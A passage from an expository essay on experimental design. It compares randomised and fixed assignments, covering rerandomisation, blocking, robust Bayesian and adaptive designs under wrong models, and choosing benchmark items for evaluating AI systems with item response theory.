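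Real data are usually less adverse than the worst case. Kallus repeatedly drew samples from the records of 442 diabetes patients and assumed a treatment that slowed every patient's disease by the same amount. Redrawing the assignment until ten recorded covariates were balanced reduced the variance of the estimated effect to about 60% of its value under complete randomisation. Balancing only the four most predictive covariates this way reduced it to about 53%. His own method, which searches for the best split under an assumed class of functions, reduced it to about 35% with all ten covariates. Complete randomisation would have required nearly three times as many patients to match that precision.

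In his simulations, though, the version of this method that assumes a straight line did much worse when the response was curved. Versions that allow almost any smooth function did well throughout. A designer can therefore gain a good deal from balancing without relying entirely on one narrow model, but must still assume that the response is not as jagged as the one in the alternating example.

### A sceptical audience

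Hardly anyone is so pessimistic as to plan only for the worst case, or so sure of a prior as to ignore it. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, put both concerns into one objective. A decision maker runs an experiment on $N$ people and then either gives a treatment to the whole population or withholds it. Let $u$ be the resulting share of successes. The decision maker chooses a design, which may be a lottery, and a rule for turning the results into a policy, so as to maximise

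$$\lambda\, E_{h_0}[u] \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\min_{h \in H} E_h[u].$$

Here $h_0$ is the decision maker's own prior, and $H$ is a set of priors held by an audience such as a drug regulator or the referees of a journal. $\lambda$ is the weight given to the decision maker's own prior. The audience can also represent the decision maker's self-doubt. If everyone in the audience had the same prior, the two terms would combine into a single term with an averaged prior, and Kasy's proof would apply again.

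With $\lambda = 1$ the decision maker is an ordinary Bayesian and some fixed assignment is optimal. With $\lambda$ slightly below 1, the decision maker also cares a little about the audience. Banerjee and colleagues show that a fixed assignment is usually still the unique best choice, better than randomising, as long as every observation is worth having.

Their case for randomising needs an assumption they call limited extrapolation. For every fixed assignment, the audience must include a sceptic whom that assignment cannot satisfy. Even if this sceptic learned the exact success rates of the people in the experiment under the conditions they received, and chose a policy on that basis, the expected success rate would be at least $\xi$ lower than if the sceptic knew everything. The sceptic's prior must also be one of those that give the lowest expected success rate to a decision maker who knows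 everything.

In their example, a fixed assignment treats the first half of the participants. One sceptic thinks the treatment either always works or never works on people like those in the second half, with even odds. The sceptic expects a 50% success rate among untreated people of either kind and among treated people like those in the first half. Treating everybody would then give a success rate of either 75% or 25%, while treating nobody would give 50%. The experiment never treats anyone in the second half, so it can't show which is true, and the sceptic expects 50% whichever policy follows. Somebody who knew the answer would choose the better policy and could expect the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%. The loss $\xi$ is therefore 1/8. A random assignment would treat about half of the people in the second half and soon show whether the treatment works on them.

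Under this assumption, every fixed assignment falls short of the best attainable value of the objective by more than $(1-\lambda)\xi$. The best randomised design falls short by at most $1/\sqrt{N}$. Randomising must therefore win once

$$N > \frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^2\, \xi^2}.$$

With $\xi = 1/8$, the proof is sure to work once the sample reaches 256 people if the decision maker gives the audience half the weight, or 6,400 if the audience gets a tenth. A lottery may be better at much smaller sample sizes. The decision maker can meet the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bound for every possible prior by running an ordinary trial, which means treating a random half of the participants and adopting whichever condition did better. This doesn't require writing down $h_0$, $H$ or $\lambda$.

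Much of this depends on limited extrapolation, which requires the variety of people to grow with the sample. If there were only ten kinds of people and everyone of one kind responded alike, a large fixed design could try both conditions on each kind and leave the sceptic with no objection. The assumption also has to exclude an audience member who is certain that everyone will fail under either condition, and for whom no experiment is worth running. Banerjee and colleagues can drop the assumption by measuring regret instead, meaning the loss from having picked the wrong policy. Choosing between two equally hopeless policies causes no regret, so the worst case is then always one in which the experiment could have helped. The drawback is that people who minimise regret can make inconsistent choices, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A.

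Banerjee and colleagues offer the model mainly to explain what experimenters do, and it fits some broad patterns. Early drug trials that test for toxicity are small, use healthy volunteers and don't randomise. A firm trying out new machinery may give it to its best teams, so that operating errors don't obscure the results. Drug companies randomise when they need a regulator's approval, and online advertisers randomise because they have so many observations that they lose very little by doing so. These examples were not a test of the theory, and each has other possible explanations.

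In the model, rules that are only nearly random have none of the benefit of randomising. Larroulet Philippi knew of no experiment that had used an apparently harmless variable in place of a lottery, but Banerjee and colleagues name one. In a study published in 2004, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer sorted schools by administrative unit and then assigned them to three groups in alphabetical order. The economist Angus Deaton criticised this in 2010, and a later paper argued that the precautions had been sufficient, a dispute that a lottery would have avoided.

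### Before or after the draw

Kasy's proof applies to minimax risk only if the adversary picks the worst case after seeing the draw. Banerjee and colleagues have the adversary choose before the draw, which reverses the conclusion.

The four units show how much this matters. Suppose the experimenter is sure that the response is either the straight line or the bend, but has no idea which. Treating the middle two units has a worst-case error of 5. Treating alternate units has a worst case of 2, and no other fixed assignment does better. Consider a lottery that treats the middle two with probability 1/5 and alternates otherwise. If the response is settled before the draw, the expected errors are

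$$\text{line: } 0.2\times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8, \qquad \text{bend: } 0.2 \times 5 + 0.8\times 1 = 1.8.$$

The lottery's worst-case expected error is 1.8, which is lower than the worst case of any fixed assignment. But an adversary who sees the draw first can choose the bend against the first assignment and the line against the second. This raises the expected error to $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, so the experimenter should alternate.

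Kallus derives a design for each order of moves. If the adversary moves after the draw, the design is the single split with the smallest worst-case error. If the adversary moves before the draw, it is the lottery over splits whose average error across draws is smallest in the worst case. The best lottery generally mixes several splits, unless the assumed responses can vary in only one way. For a large class of smoothness assumptions, Kallus shows that the best single split is the one a Bayesian would choose under a normal prior whose covariances match the assumption.

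In most experiments, the random draw does not change how participants would respond to each treatment. An adversary who can rearrange the responses after the draw is therefore more powerful than anything an ordinary experimenter faces. This favours the order that Banerjee and colleagues use, in which the adversary acts before the draw. It would be different if people could see the assignment and respond to it.

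The worst-case guarantee applies to the lottery, but an experimenter ends up with one assignment, and its worst case is as bad as that of any other equal split. Banerjee and colleagues accept that a lottery helps people with different priors to agree "ex ante, but not ex post", since somebody who studies the assignment that was drawn may well find a fault in it. Critics of a published experiment usually respond after the draw, when they can look for such faults.

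I think the guarantee keeps most of its value after the draw as long as the assignment looks unremarkable. With 200 units, a root mean squared bias of $0.14s$ implies, by Chebyshev's inequality, that at most 8% of the equal splits have a bias above $0.5s$, whatever the response. If inspecting the assignment tells the experimenter nothing about whether it is one of the 8%, they have no reason to become less confident. The difficulty arises when the inspection does give them information about the bias.

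### The ugly draw

*Objective and subjective interpretations of probability*, a blog post, reproduces a story about this from a monograph by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

*Objective and subjective interpretations of probability* describes a metallurgist who wants to test how heat affects the strength of a metal bar. He plans to saw the bar into six pieces and put the first two in a hot oven, the next two in a medium one and the last two in a cool one. His friend the statistician is horrified, because the bar may be stronger at one end, and makes him randomise. The draw produces exactly the layout the metallurgist had planned. He says they obviously can't use it, and the statistician says they have to.

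There are 90 ways to divide six pieces between three ovens, two to each, so a particular bad layout will come up about once in 90 experiments. Chernoff thinks that the statistician may ignore the layout if he only wants to be fair, since the overestimates and underestimates cancel over many draws. A statistician who rejects the layout can no longer say in advance how well the procedure works, because he is prepared to change it after seeing the draw. A Bayesian has to take the layout into account and will reject it.

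Urbach and Worrall objected to randomising in general because a draw can be unlucky, and wanted experimenters to balance the groups deliberately instead. The $n-1$ result doesn't meet this objection, because it compares what could happen before the draw, and the metallurgist already knows that the layout he has drawn would confound heat with position.

### Blocking first

The metallurgist could have prevented the bad layout by treating the first three pieces as one block and the last three as another, then sending one piece from each block to each oven at random. If strength changes steadily along the bar, the resulting error in comparing the hot and cool ovens depends on the gap between the average positions of their pieces. The mean square of that gap falls from 3.5 under a full lottery to 1.0 with the blocks.

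Larroulet Philippi points out that most experimenters in development economics already do this. Worrall knew about blocking but set it aside because he thought most defenders of randomising had the simple lottery in mind. Once the experimenter has blocked on everything recorded, the remaining dispute is about how to assign units within the blocks. That choice matters less after blocking, since the recorded covariates often include the ones with the largest effects. Urbach thought it unusual for an experimenter to suspect that a factor matters but have no way to detect it. Larroulet Philippi finds this far too optimistic, and gives the example of wages, which depend on motivation and family connections. Researchers rarely have data on either.

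Blocking on the wrong thing does little harm in the worst case. For matched pairs with a coin flip in each, the expected squared bias is

$$E[b^2] = \frac{4}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} (g_a - g_b)^2 \;\le\; \frac{8G}{n^2},$$

which is less than twice the figure for complete randomisation. The bend shows this limit at work, with a squared bias of 2 for pairwise randomisation against 4/3 for the full lottery. An experimenter who pairs badly can therefore at most double the expected squared bias, whereas one who fixes the whole assignment can multiply it by $n-1$. This seems to me the best practical answer to Urbach and Worrall.

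### Drawing again

Blocking is difficult with many covariates, and experimenters often inspect the draw and repeat it if they dislike it. The practice is as old as randomised experiments. The statistician William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", said in 1938 that it would be pedantic to use an arrangement already known to be misleading. Martinez and Teira (2024), in *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, cite a colleague's recollection that Fisher would redraw too, although he never defended this in print.

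An experimenter can answer Chernoff's complaint about changing the rules by writing down the rule for redrawing beforehand. An analyst can then repeat the whole procedure, including redraws, on a computer to see how large a difference between the groups it would produce if the treatment did nothing. The remaining drawback is that each redraw brings the design closer to a fixed assignment.

Banerjee and colleagues work out how fast this happens. If the experimenter draws $K$ assignments and keeps the best balanced, the shortfall from the best attainable success rate is at most

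$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{N}}$$

under every prior, compared with $\sqrt{1/N}$ for a single draw. With 10,000 people, the limit is 1 percentage point for a single draw and 4.3 points for the best of 100. The logarithm keeps the cost low, and the bound is conservative. But if $K$ reaches $2^N$, the design is fixed in all but name, and the shortfall no longer vanishes as the sample grows.

The danger is greatest for an experimenter who sets a strict target for balance and redraws until some assignment meets it. Perhaps only a handful do, and the experimenter may not realise this. Banerjee and colleagues suggest drawing no more than 100 assignments, or $N$ if that is smaller. The best of 100 has a better than 99% chance of being among the best-balanced 5% of all assignments. Their bound doesn't depend on how the experimenter chooses among the draws, so a funder or a local community could make the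 choice.

In practice, this is very close to what Kasy recommends. Keeping the best of 500 draws, as he suggests, raises the limit for 10,000 people from 4.3 points to 5.0. He regards the random draws as a convenient way to search, while Banerjee and colleagues regard them as the source of the guarantee.

Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Rerandomization Designs via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments*, propose a way to choose how much balance to require. Planning for the worst possible pattern of unrecorded influences leads back to complete randomisation, which they call "punitively conservative", while planning for the average pattern leads to a single assignment. They propose planning for a bad but not impossible pattern, for example one whose expected error only 5% of patterns would exceed, and choosing the balance threshold that makes this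 error smallest. Identifying the worst 5% of patterns requires assuming a probability distribution for the unrecorded influences. They use this distribution only to set the threshold and not to analyse the results, so a wrong assumption reduces precision but doesn't invalidate the conclusion.

### Imbalance as imprecision

Martinez and Teira think that Worrall's objection rests on John Stuart Mill's old idea that an experiment needs two groups alike in every respect except the one under study. They agree with Worrall that randomising cannot guarantee this. Fisher instead wanted to judge, from the variation within each group, how much the uncontrolled causes could have contributed to the difference between the groups.

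On that view, imbalance makes a result less precise but not invalid. Martinez and Teira borrow an example from Senn. In one trial, 71 patients each served as their own control, and the 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.1 to 0.23. In a smaller trial of the same treatments, each patient received only one of them, and the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.74. The second interval is much wider, but its width already allows for the differences between patients.

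This is a good answer to the worry that some unknown factor may be out of balance. It helps the metallurgist less, because he can see the fault in his layout. A margin of error that averages over all 90 layouts is too narrow for his, although it is wider than most of the others need.

Martinez and Teira also argue to Bayesians that Kasy's best assignment will persuade only people who share the prior about which covariates matter. Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright had objected that refusing to use prior knowledge prevents science from accumulating. Martinez and Teira reply that blocking uses such knowledge, and that researchers at the edge of a field often disagree about what to control for. Worrall's preferred remedy, blinding, doesn't help here, since nobody can choose covariates without knowing what they are. Martinez and Teira support their claim about disagreement with the history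 of science, but they don't show how often a randomised result has ended such a dispute.

### Whether noise can help

A reader's comment on *Objective and subjective interpretations of probability* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for any randomised method there is a better one without randomness, but that finding it takes more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, defended a similar principle in *Worse Than Random*, a 2008 essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that if adding noise improves a method, the method must have been doing worse than chance, and anyone who knows why can build a better method without noise. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed on the same forum in *The Power of Noise* (2014). He accepted that a Bayesian with a full set of beliefs never needs to randomise, but argued that randomness is valuable to someone who wants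 a guarantee against an adversary or an unknown environment.

The line and the bend support both positions. Complete randomisation beats 0110 under the bend. An experimenter who understands why can switch to alternating, which has errors of 2 and 1 and beats complete randomisation under both responses, as Yudkowsky's principle predicts. But the lottery that alternates four times out of five has a worst case of 1.8, and further thought cannot find a fixed assignment of these four units, with the same estimate, whose worst case is below 2.

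Yudkowsky could reply that the experimenter should ask how likely the bend is. Treating the middle two units has a lower expected error than the lottery if that probability is below one in five, and alternating does if it is above. The lottery is useful to an experimenter who can't tell whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

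## What happens when a wrong model chooses the data

In the four-unit experiment, the experimenter used a model to choose the assignment but then compared two averages. Evaluators often use a model for the analysis as well. If that model is wrong, they may collect data that fit it perfectly, which leaves them unable to see the error.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose each request in a large log has one recorded feature $x$, such as its length, rescaled to run evenly from −1 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. The failure rate at $x$ is $x^2$, so the shortest and longest requests always fail and medium ones almost never do. Over the whole log, the failure rate is

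$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The evaluator assumes instead that the failure rate follows a straight line. The failure rates at the two ends determine the line, and the average over the log is halfway between them. Before grading anything, the evaluator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at each end.

Under this model, the best design tests only the two ends, whatever the evaluator wants to know about the line. If the line is right, the failure rate at any point in between is a weighted average of the two end rates. Grading a request at such a point is like tossing a weighted coin to choose an end, grading a request from that end, and then forgetting which end it was. Remembering the end can only help. By Kasy's averaging argument, one of the two ends is at least as good a choice as tossing the coin, so the evaluator has no reason to test the middle.

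The log's true failure rate is 33%. With 100 tests at each end, all 200 answers are failures, and the evaluator's posterior mean for the rate is 99.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 1,000 tests at each end, the mean is 99.9% and the standard deviation is 0.07 points.

Now suppose the evaluator draws 200 requests at random from the log and fits the same kind of line. The best-fitting line is nearly flat at about 33%, and the estimated average has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Although this line can't predict which requests fail, since it gives medium and extreme requests almost the same failure rate, it gets the average right.

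The two designs disagree because the best-fitting line depends on where the evaluator tests. If the test points are symmetric around zero, the best-fitting line is flat and its height is the average of $x^2$ over those points. If the true response were a straight line, every design with at least two different points would lead to that line.

| Where the tests are | Estimated failure rate for the log |
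|---|---|
| The two ends | 100% |
| Half at the ends, half drawn at random | 67% |
| Five evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 | 50% |
| −0.577 and 0.577 | 33% |
| Random draw from the log | 33% |

The random draw would work whatever the shape of the curve. As in Lin's regressions, the fitted line's errors add up to zero, so its average prediction for the graded cases equals the share of those cases that are failures. Because the cases are drawn at random, that share equals, on average, the share of failures in the whole log.

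Fixed designs can also get the average right. The points −0.577 and 0.577 ($\pm 1/\sqrt{3}$) give the right average for any response that is a polynomial of degree three or less, but an evaluator needs to know that the response is of this kind before relying on them. The second row shows that adding some random draws isn't enough if the evaluator weights all the grades equally. Weighting by the selection probabilities would bring the estimate back to 33%, because each deliberately chosen request would then represent only itself.

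A random sample can also help the evaluator notice the mistake. About 67 of the 200 requests will fall in the middle third of the range. Any straight line implies that the failure rate there equals the overall rate, so the evaluator should expect about 22 failures among them but will see only two or three.

### When the results decide what to test next

An *adaptive design* uses the results so far to choose the next case. In the straight-line example, this doesn't correct the wrong model. The coin argument holds after every grade, so the evaluator tests an end, sees a failure, updates the line and tests an end again. After 200 such grades, a request at $x=0$ has only a 1% chance of passing under the model, although it is certain to pass. Testing it would be very informative, but under the model that test is never worth more than another test at an end.

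With noisier data, early mistakes can also lead the experimenter to run later tests in the wrong places. In one example from Barlas and colleagues, the experimenter tries to locate two hidden sources by measuring signal strength at chosen points. When the model is right, the standard Bayesian method clusters measurements around both sources. When some readings are corrupted and the model doesn't allow for this, the method wrongly estimates which areas need more exploration and fails to find the sources.

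Active learning is the machine-learning term for choosing training examples adaptively. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) showed that a model's average error on examples chosen this way is a biased estimate of its average error over the population. They corrected the bias with weights based on the selection probabilities, which requires choosing each example at random with known probability. The correction helped simple models such as linear regression, but it could hurt large neural networks trained on little data, because the selection bias partly offset the networks' tendency to overfit.

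In *Characterizing the Robustness of Bayesian Adaptive Experimental Designs to Active Learning Bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in Bayesian adaptive experiments. They showed that, for linear models, the bias grows as the model gets further from the truth. Models that assumed more noise in the observations were less affected.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the resulting prediction error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true response, $\bar f$ the function in the model that fits best over the whole target population, and $\hat f$ the function fitted to the cases actually tested. Averaging over the target population,

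$$E[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)].$$

The first term is the error that remains with the best possible fit, and the second comes from fitting the wrong cases or too few of them. The third is *error amplification*. It is positive if the fitting error tends to push predictions further in the direction in which the model is already wrong, and negative if the two errors tend to offset each other. For the line fitted at the two ends, $\bar f$ is 1/3 and $\hat f$ is close to 1, so the three terms are about 4/45, 20/45 and 0. Choosing the ends has made the mean squared error six times as large as it would be with the best fit.

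Tang and colleagues propose two rules for choosing cases. The standard Bayesian rule picks the case with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the evaluator expects the result to change their beliefs. The first proposed rule, R-I, multiplies this gain by a factor that favours cases that make the tested set more like the target population. The second, R-IDeA, adds a factor that favours cases where the current fit is far from a second fitted function, which stands in for the unknown $\bar f$. Both rules always pick the case with the highest score, so the earlier results fully determine each choice. The rules are meant for models with the wrong shape, but the evaluator has to know what the target population looks like.

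They compared these rules with the standard one and with random draws from the target population on three simulated problems. In the first, the model was a straight line and the true response was $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$ plus noise. R-IDeA predicted best, and R-I also predicted better than the standard rule and the random draws. R-IDeA also did best at locating signal sources and at modelling the concentration of a drug in the blood, although in both problems the cases it tested were the least representative.

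So a random draw isn't always the best way to collect data for a wrong model, at least when the aim is to predict individual outcomes well. The experiments didn't test estimates of an average, which is the estimand in the request log. They also don't show that avoiding amplification caused the improvement. When a line is fitted to a curve, the errors of the best line are uncorrelated with every other line, so the third term is exactly zero, and R-IDeA's advantage in the first experiment must have come from the second term.

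Barlas and colleagues later included R-IDeA in their own comparisons, where the model errors were outliers and wrong noise distributions. In the drug problem, they left it off the plot because its predictions were so much worse than the other methods'. When the model was right, all the methods except R-IDeA and random selection of measurements located the sources about equally well.

### Updating more cautiously

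A Bayesian can reply that these are failures of inference and that the cure is better inference, with no need for a lottery. One option is to keep the model but trust it less. Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss $\ell_\theta$, which measures how badly the parameter $\theta$ fits an observation, and update by

$$\pi(\theta \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, e^{-\omega\, \ell_\theta(x,y)}.$$

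The learning rate $\omega$ controls how strongly the data affect the updated beliefs. Setting $\omega = 1$ and using the negative log-likelihood as the loss gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Another loss gives less weight to observations far from the model's predictions. The experimenter then chooses the case expected to change the resulting, more cautious beliefs the most. The design is again fixed, apart from noise in the computation.

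They tested the cautious method on four problems, each with a correct model, with outliers, and with a wrong noise distribution. In the drug problem, with five measurement times to choose and a 50% chance of outliers, it predicted better than the standard method. It also predicted better than the same cautious update with randomly chosen times, so both the update and the choice of times helped. But when the model was correct, it learned too slowly and fell behind the standard method. In the problem of locating signal sources, with 30 measurements, it did only slightly worse than the standard method when the model was correct, and better when there were outliers.

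None of this helps with the straight line, because every grade at the two ends is a failure and there are no outliers to discount. If the evaluator uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss and sets $\omega = 0.2$, the 200 grades count as 40. The estimate is then 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With 2,000 grades it is 99.5%. The estimate still converges to the wrong answer, but more slowly. In Barlas and colleagues' linear regression problem, where the true response was a line, most methods, robust or not, kept testing at the extremes.

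Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a similar update from a game. The experimenter chooses a lottery over designs. An adversary, called nature, sees the lottery but not the draw, and then changes the process that generates the data so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Nature has a limited budget $\rho$ for the changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model and averaged over the lottery. Against the worst change, the experimenter's best update is

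$$q(\theta \mid x, \xi) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, p(x \mid \theta, \xi)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where $\xi$ is the design and $x$ the result. A larger budget means a smaller $\alpha$, so the data count for less.

This looks like the worst-case argument for randomising, with an adversary who moves before the draw. But in this game some fixed design is as good as any lottery. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that the worst-case value of a lottery $\pi$ is

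$$\sup_{\beta > 0}\Big\{ E_\pi[J_\beta(\xi)] - \beta\rho \Big\},$$

where $J_\beta(\xi)$ is a score for each design. For any $\beta$, Kasy's averaging argument applies to these scores, so mixing designs cannot raise the value. Nature's budget is an average over the lottery, which means that nature can spend more of it on the designs that would be most informative and less on the others. Mixing therefore gives the experimenter no protection.

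They use a lottery for a computational reason. In most problems they can only estimate the score by simulation, and an experimenter who picks the design with the highest estimate may pick one whose estimate was high by luck. Starting from a uniform distribution, they instead draw designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde{I}}$, where $\tilde I$ is the estimated score. In one regression problem, this reduced the average loss relative to the best design from 0.327 to 0.077. They set $\lambda$ to a million, so a difference of 0.00001 in the estimated score makes one design 22,000 times as likely as another. This is close to a fixed choice, and it leaves some designs with too small a chance of selection for weighting to work.

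In their tests, the model's noise was wrong but its average response was right. For a linear regression with occasional extreme errors, the root mean squared error of the estimates was 0.257 with the standard optimal design and update, and 0.247 with the robust ones at $\alpha = 0.056$. With randomly chosen designs, it was 0.682 with the standard update and 0.462 with the robust one. Choosing the design well therefore reduced the error more than robustness did, as one would expect when the line itself is correct.

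They also simulated a test of two product variants on 100 people, where the design was the number of people who got variant A. The results varied more than the model allowed for. Under the standard criterion, 41 people got variant A and the error was 0.106. Under the robust criterion at $\alpha = 0.147$, nobody got it and the error was 0.071. An experimenter using that design would rely on the prior alone for variant A. This worked in the simulation because the true success rates were drawn from the same prior. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce overly conservative designs. When the model is right, the smaller $\alpha$ also means that the experimenter learns less from each result.

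### Using a richer model

The other Bayesian option is to use a more flexible model. If the evaluator allows a quadratic, a standard optimal design tests the two ends and the middle. When the failure rate is $x^2$, this gives the right curve and the right average. But if the failure rate is $x^4$, the rates at those three points are still 1, 0 and 1, so the evaluator again concludes that the curve is $x^2$ and the average is 33%, when the true average is 20%. Fitting the same quadratic to a random sample would give an average of about 20%.

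Some robust methods stop at this stage because they assume that the true model is on a known list. A more ambitious Bayesian would use a *Gaussian process*, a prior like Kasy's over a wide range of smooth functions. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe work that adds a Gaussian process to a simpler model to account for that model's errors. The evaluator then remains uncertain about any part of the range far from a test, and therefore has reason to spread the tests out.

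Evenly spaced tests work very well when there is only one feature. An evaluator who grades 200 evenly spaced requests gets a standard error of 2.6 points for the average, compared with 3.3 for a simple random sample of the same size. This fixed design beats simple random sampling whenever the curve is smooth enough that the gaps between tests don't matter. The evaluator could get almost the same precision by dividing the range into 200 equal intervals and drawing one request at random from each. That estimate is right on average even if the curve isn't smooth.

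Spreading the tests out is much harder when requests have many features, as in the Robins–Ritov example, and the evaluator then relies heavily on assumptions about which requests are alike. A richer model also reduces precision. If the true relationship is a straight line, an evaluator who allows for many possible curves learns less about it from the same number of tests than one who assumes a straight line.

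### A time trend left out of the model

Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, give the clearest recent comparison of fixed and random designs under a wrong model. They study how often to switch treatment in a trial on a single subject, such as a patient who takes a drug in some weeks and not in others, or an online platform that turns a feature on and off. In their model, the outcome in each period is a constant plus the effects of the treatment in that period and in a few earlier ones, plus independent noise.

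In the simulations of wrong models, the aim is to estimate the total effect of continued treatment. The analyst assumes that treatment affects the outcome for three periods. The true effect in each of these periods is 1, so the true total is 3. The outcome also rises with the logarithm of time, but the model omits this trend. In one further simulation, the errors are strongly correlated from one period to the next. In another, the treatment also has an effect in a fourth period, which makes the true total 4.

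They compare four designs. The experimenter can toss a coin in every period, or toss one only at preset times and keep the result in between. Under random switching, the experimenter changes condition in each period with a probability chosen to make the model's predicted error small. Under cyclic switching, blocks of treatment and no treatment alternate, all of the same length, with the length chosen in the same way. The mean squared errors are:

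| Design | Time trend left out | Correlated errors | Fourth period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss every period | 0.397 | 0.299 | 1.235 |
| Coin toss at preset times | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.304 |
| Random switching | 0.353 | 0.114 | 0.069 |
| Cyclic switching | 1.626 | 0.128 | 0.035 |

When the model omits the trend, cyclic switching has the smallest variance of the four designs, at 0.034, but it underestimates the total effect by 1.26 on average. The experimenter would report an effect of about 1.7 instead of the true value of 3, with a narrow margin of error.

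Guo and Liang's formula for the variance helps explain this. For the total effect over three periods, the variance is proportional to $4\ell/(\ell-2)$ when each block lasts $\ell$ periods. It falls as the blocks get longer, so minimising it under the model leads to a few long blocks. In the extreme case, the subject gets the treatment for the first half of the trial and nothing for the second. If the trial has 100 periods, the rising trend alone makes the treatment look worse by 1.24, which is close to the bias in the simulation. The analyst could add a trend to the model afterwards, but with these data a treatment effect would look the same as a sudden step in the trend.

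Randomising prevents a systematic link between treatment and time, but it does not protect against a model that omits the effect of treatment three periods earlier. When the experimenter tosses a coin in every period, that earlier treatment is unrelated to the more recent ones, so the analyst estimates only the three effects in the model and reports about 3 instead of 4. With long blocks, nearly every treated period follows at least three other treated periods, so the comparison includes the fourth effect even though the model omits it.

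Tossing a coin every period is also less precise than using long blocks for estimating the total effect when the model is right. Under the same formula, the variance is proportional to 12 for the coin and to about 4 for long blocks, so the experimenter needs about three times as many periods to get the same precision with the coin. However, Guo and Liang find that tossing a coin every period is the best of their random switching designs for estimating the effect in one particular period, so the loss of precision depends on the estimand. Random switching with a well-chosen probability was a reasonable compromise in all three simulations.

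### A lottery among the designs the model favours

An experimenter can use a model to exclude poor assignments and then draw at random from the rest. *Model-assisted design of experiments in the presence of network correlated outcomes* (Basse and Airoldi, 2015) does this for experiments on social networks. In its model, the time a user spends on a website depends on the habits of the user and the user's connections. Connected users therefore tend to have similar outcomes, and a group of popular users tends to spend more time on the site whichever version it sees.

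The experimenter draws assignments at random until one has equal group sizes and, in one version, the same average number of connections in both groups. They can also require the error the model predicts for an assignment to be among the lowest, say in the bottom 5%. The model predicts less error when users who share many connections are in different groups. The experimenter then analyses the results with a simple difference in means, which doesn't use the model.

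The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. Let $Z$ be an assignment with equal groups, $\bar Z$ the same assignment with the groups swapped, and $\tau$ the true average effect. Adding the two estimates gives

$$\hat\tau(Z) + \hat\tau(\bar Z) = 2\tau,$$

because each user's outcome under each condition appears once in the sum. If an assignment meets Basse and Airoldi's conditions, so does its mirror image, and the lottery is equally likely to pick either. The errors therefore cancel on average, whatever determines the outcomes, as long as one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

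Basse and Airoldi prove that restricting the lottery in this way doesn't increase the expected variance when the model is right. In a simulated network of 500 users, the restricted lottery produced shorter confidence intervals than complete randomisation. It is a little less precise than the single best assignment, but it protects the experimenter against bias from any error in the outcome model.

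That protection may be weak if very few assignments qualify. Basse and Airoldi guarantee only that at least two do, and choosing at random between two mirror-image assignments gives no more protection than Kasy's coin toss between 0110 and 1001.

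## Choosing which test items an AI system is given

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers run the same benchmarks on every new version of a system, and often on dozens of saved copies from a single training run, so the total cost can be high. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, has about 12,000 items. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 for running one system on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Some items also cost far more than others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that the average item in a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as a typical exam question about world religions.

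Evaluators can estimate a system's score on a whole benchmark by running only part of it. They could choose the items at random. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers, and many of the methods in them instead choose items using a model of earlier systems' results. Researchers can compare the two approaches unusually well when they already have full results for hundreds of systems, because they can check any short test against the score on the whole benchmark.

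### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Many of these methods use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people. It gives each item a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and each system an ability $\theta$. The probability that the system passes item $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. The evaluator estimates every $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the results of earlier systems, then holds them fixed and uses a new system's answers to estimate its $\theta$.

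Some items reveal more about $\theta$ than others. The standard measure is the Fisher information,

$$I_j = a_j^2\, p_j(1-p_j),$$

and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the system passes half the time contributes 0.25, while one it passes 95% of the time contributes 0.0475. The evaluator needs about five of the easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item.

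In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) use earlier results to build a short test that every new system takes. One of their methods groups items on which earlier systems tended to succeed or fail together, and picks a representative of each group. They claim that 100 curated items are enough to estimate a system's score on MMLU, an older benchmark with about 14,000 items, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. For a system that passes half the items, 100 randomly chosen items would give an average error of about 4 points.

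Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose items one at a time, as some computerised exams do. After each answer, the evaluator updates the estimate of $\theta$ and gives the system the unused item with the most information at the new estimate. Stronger systems therefore get harder items.

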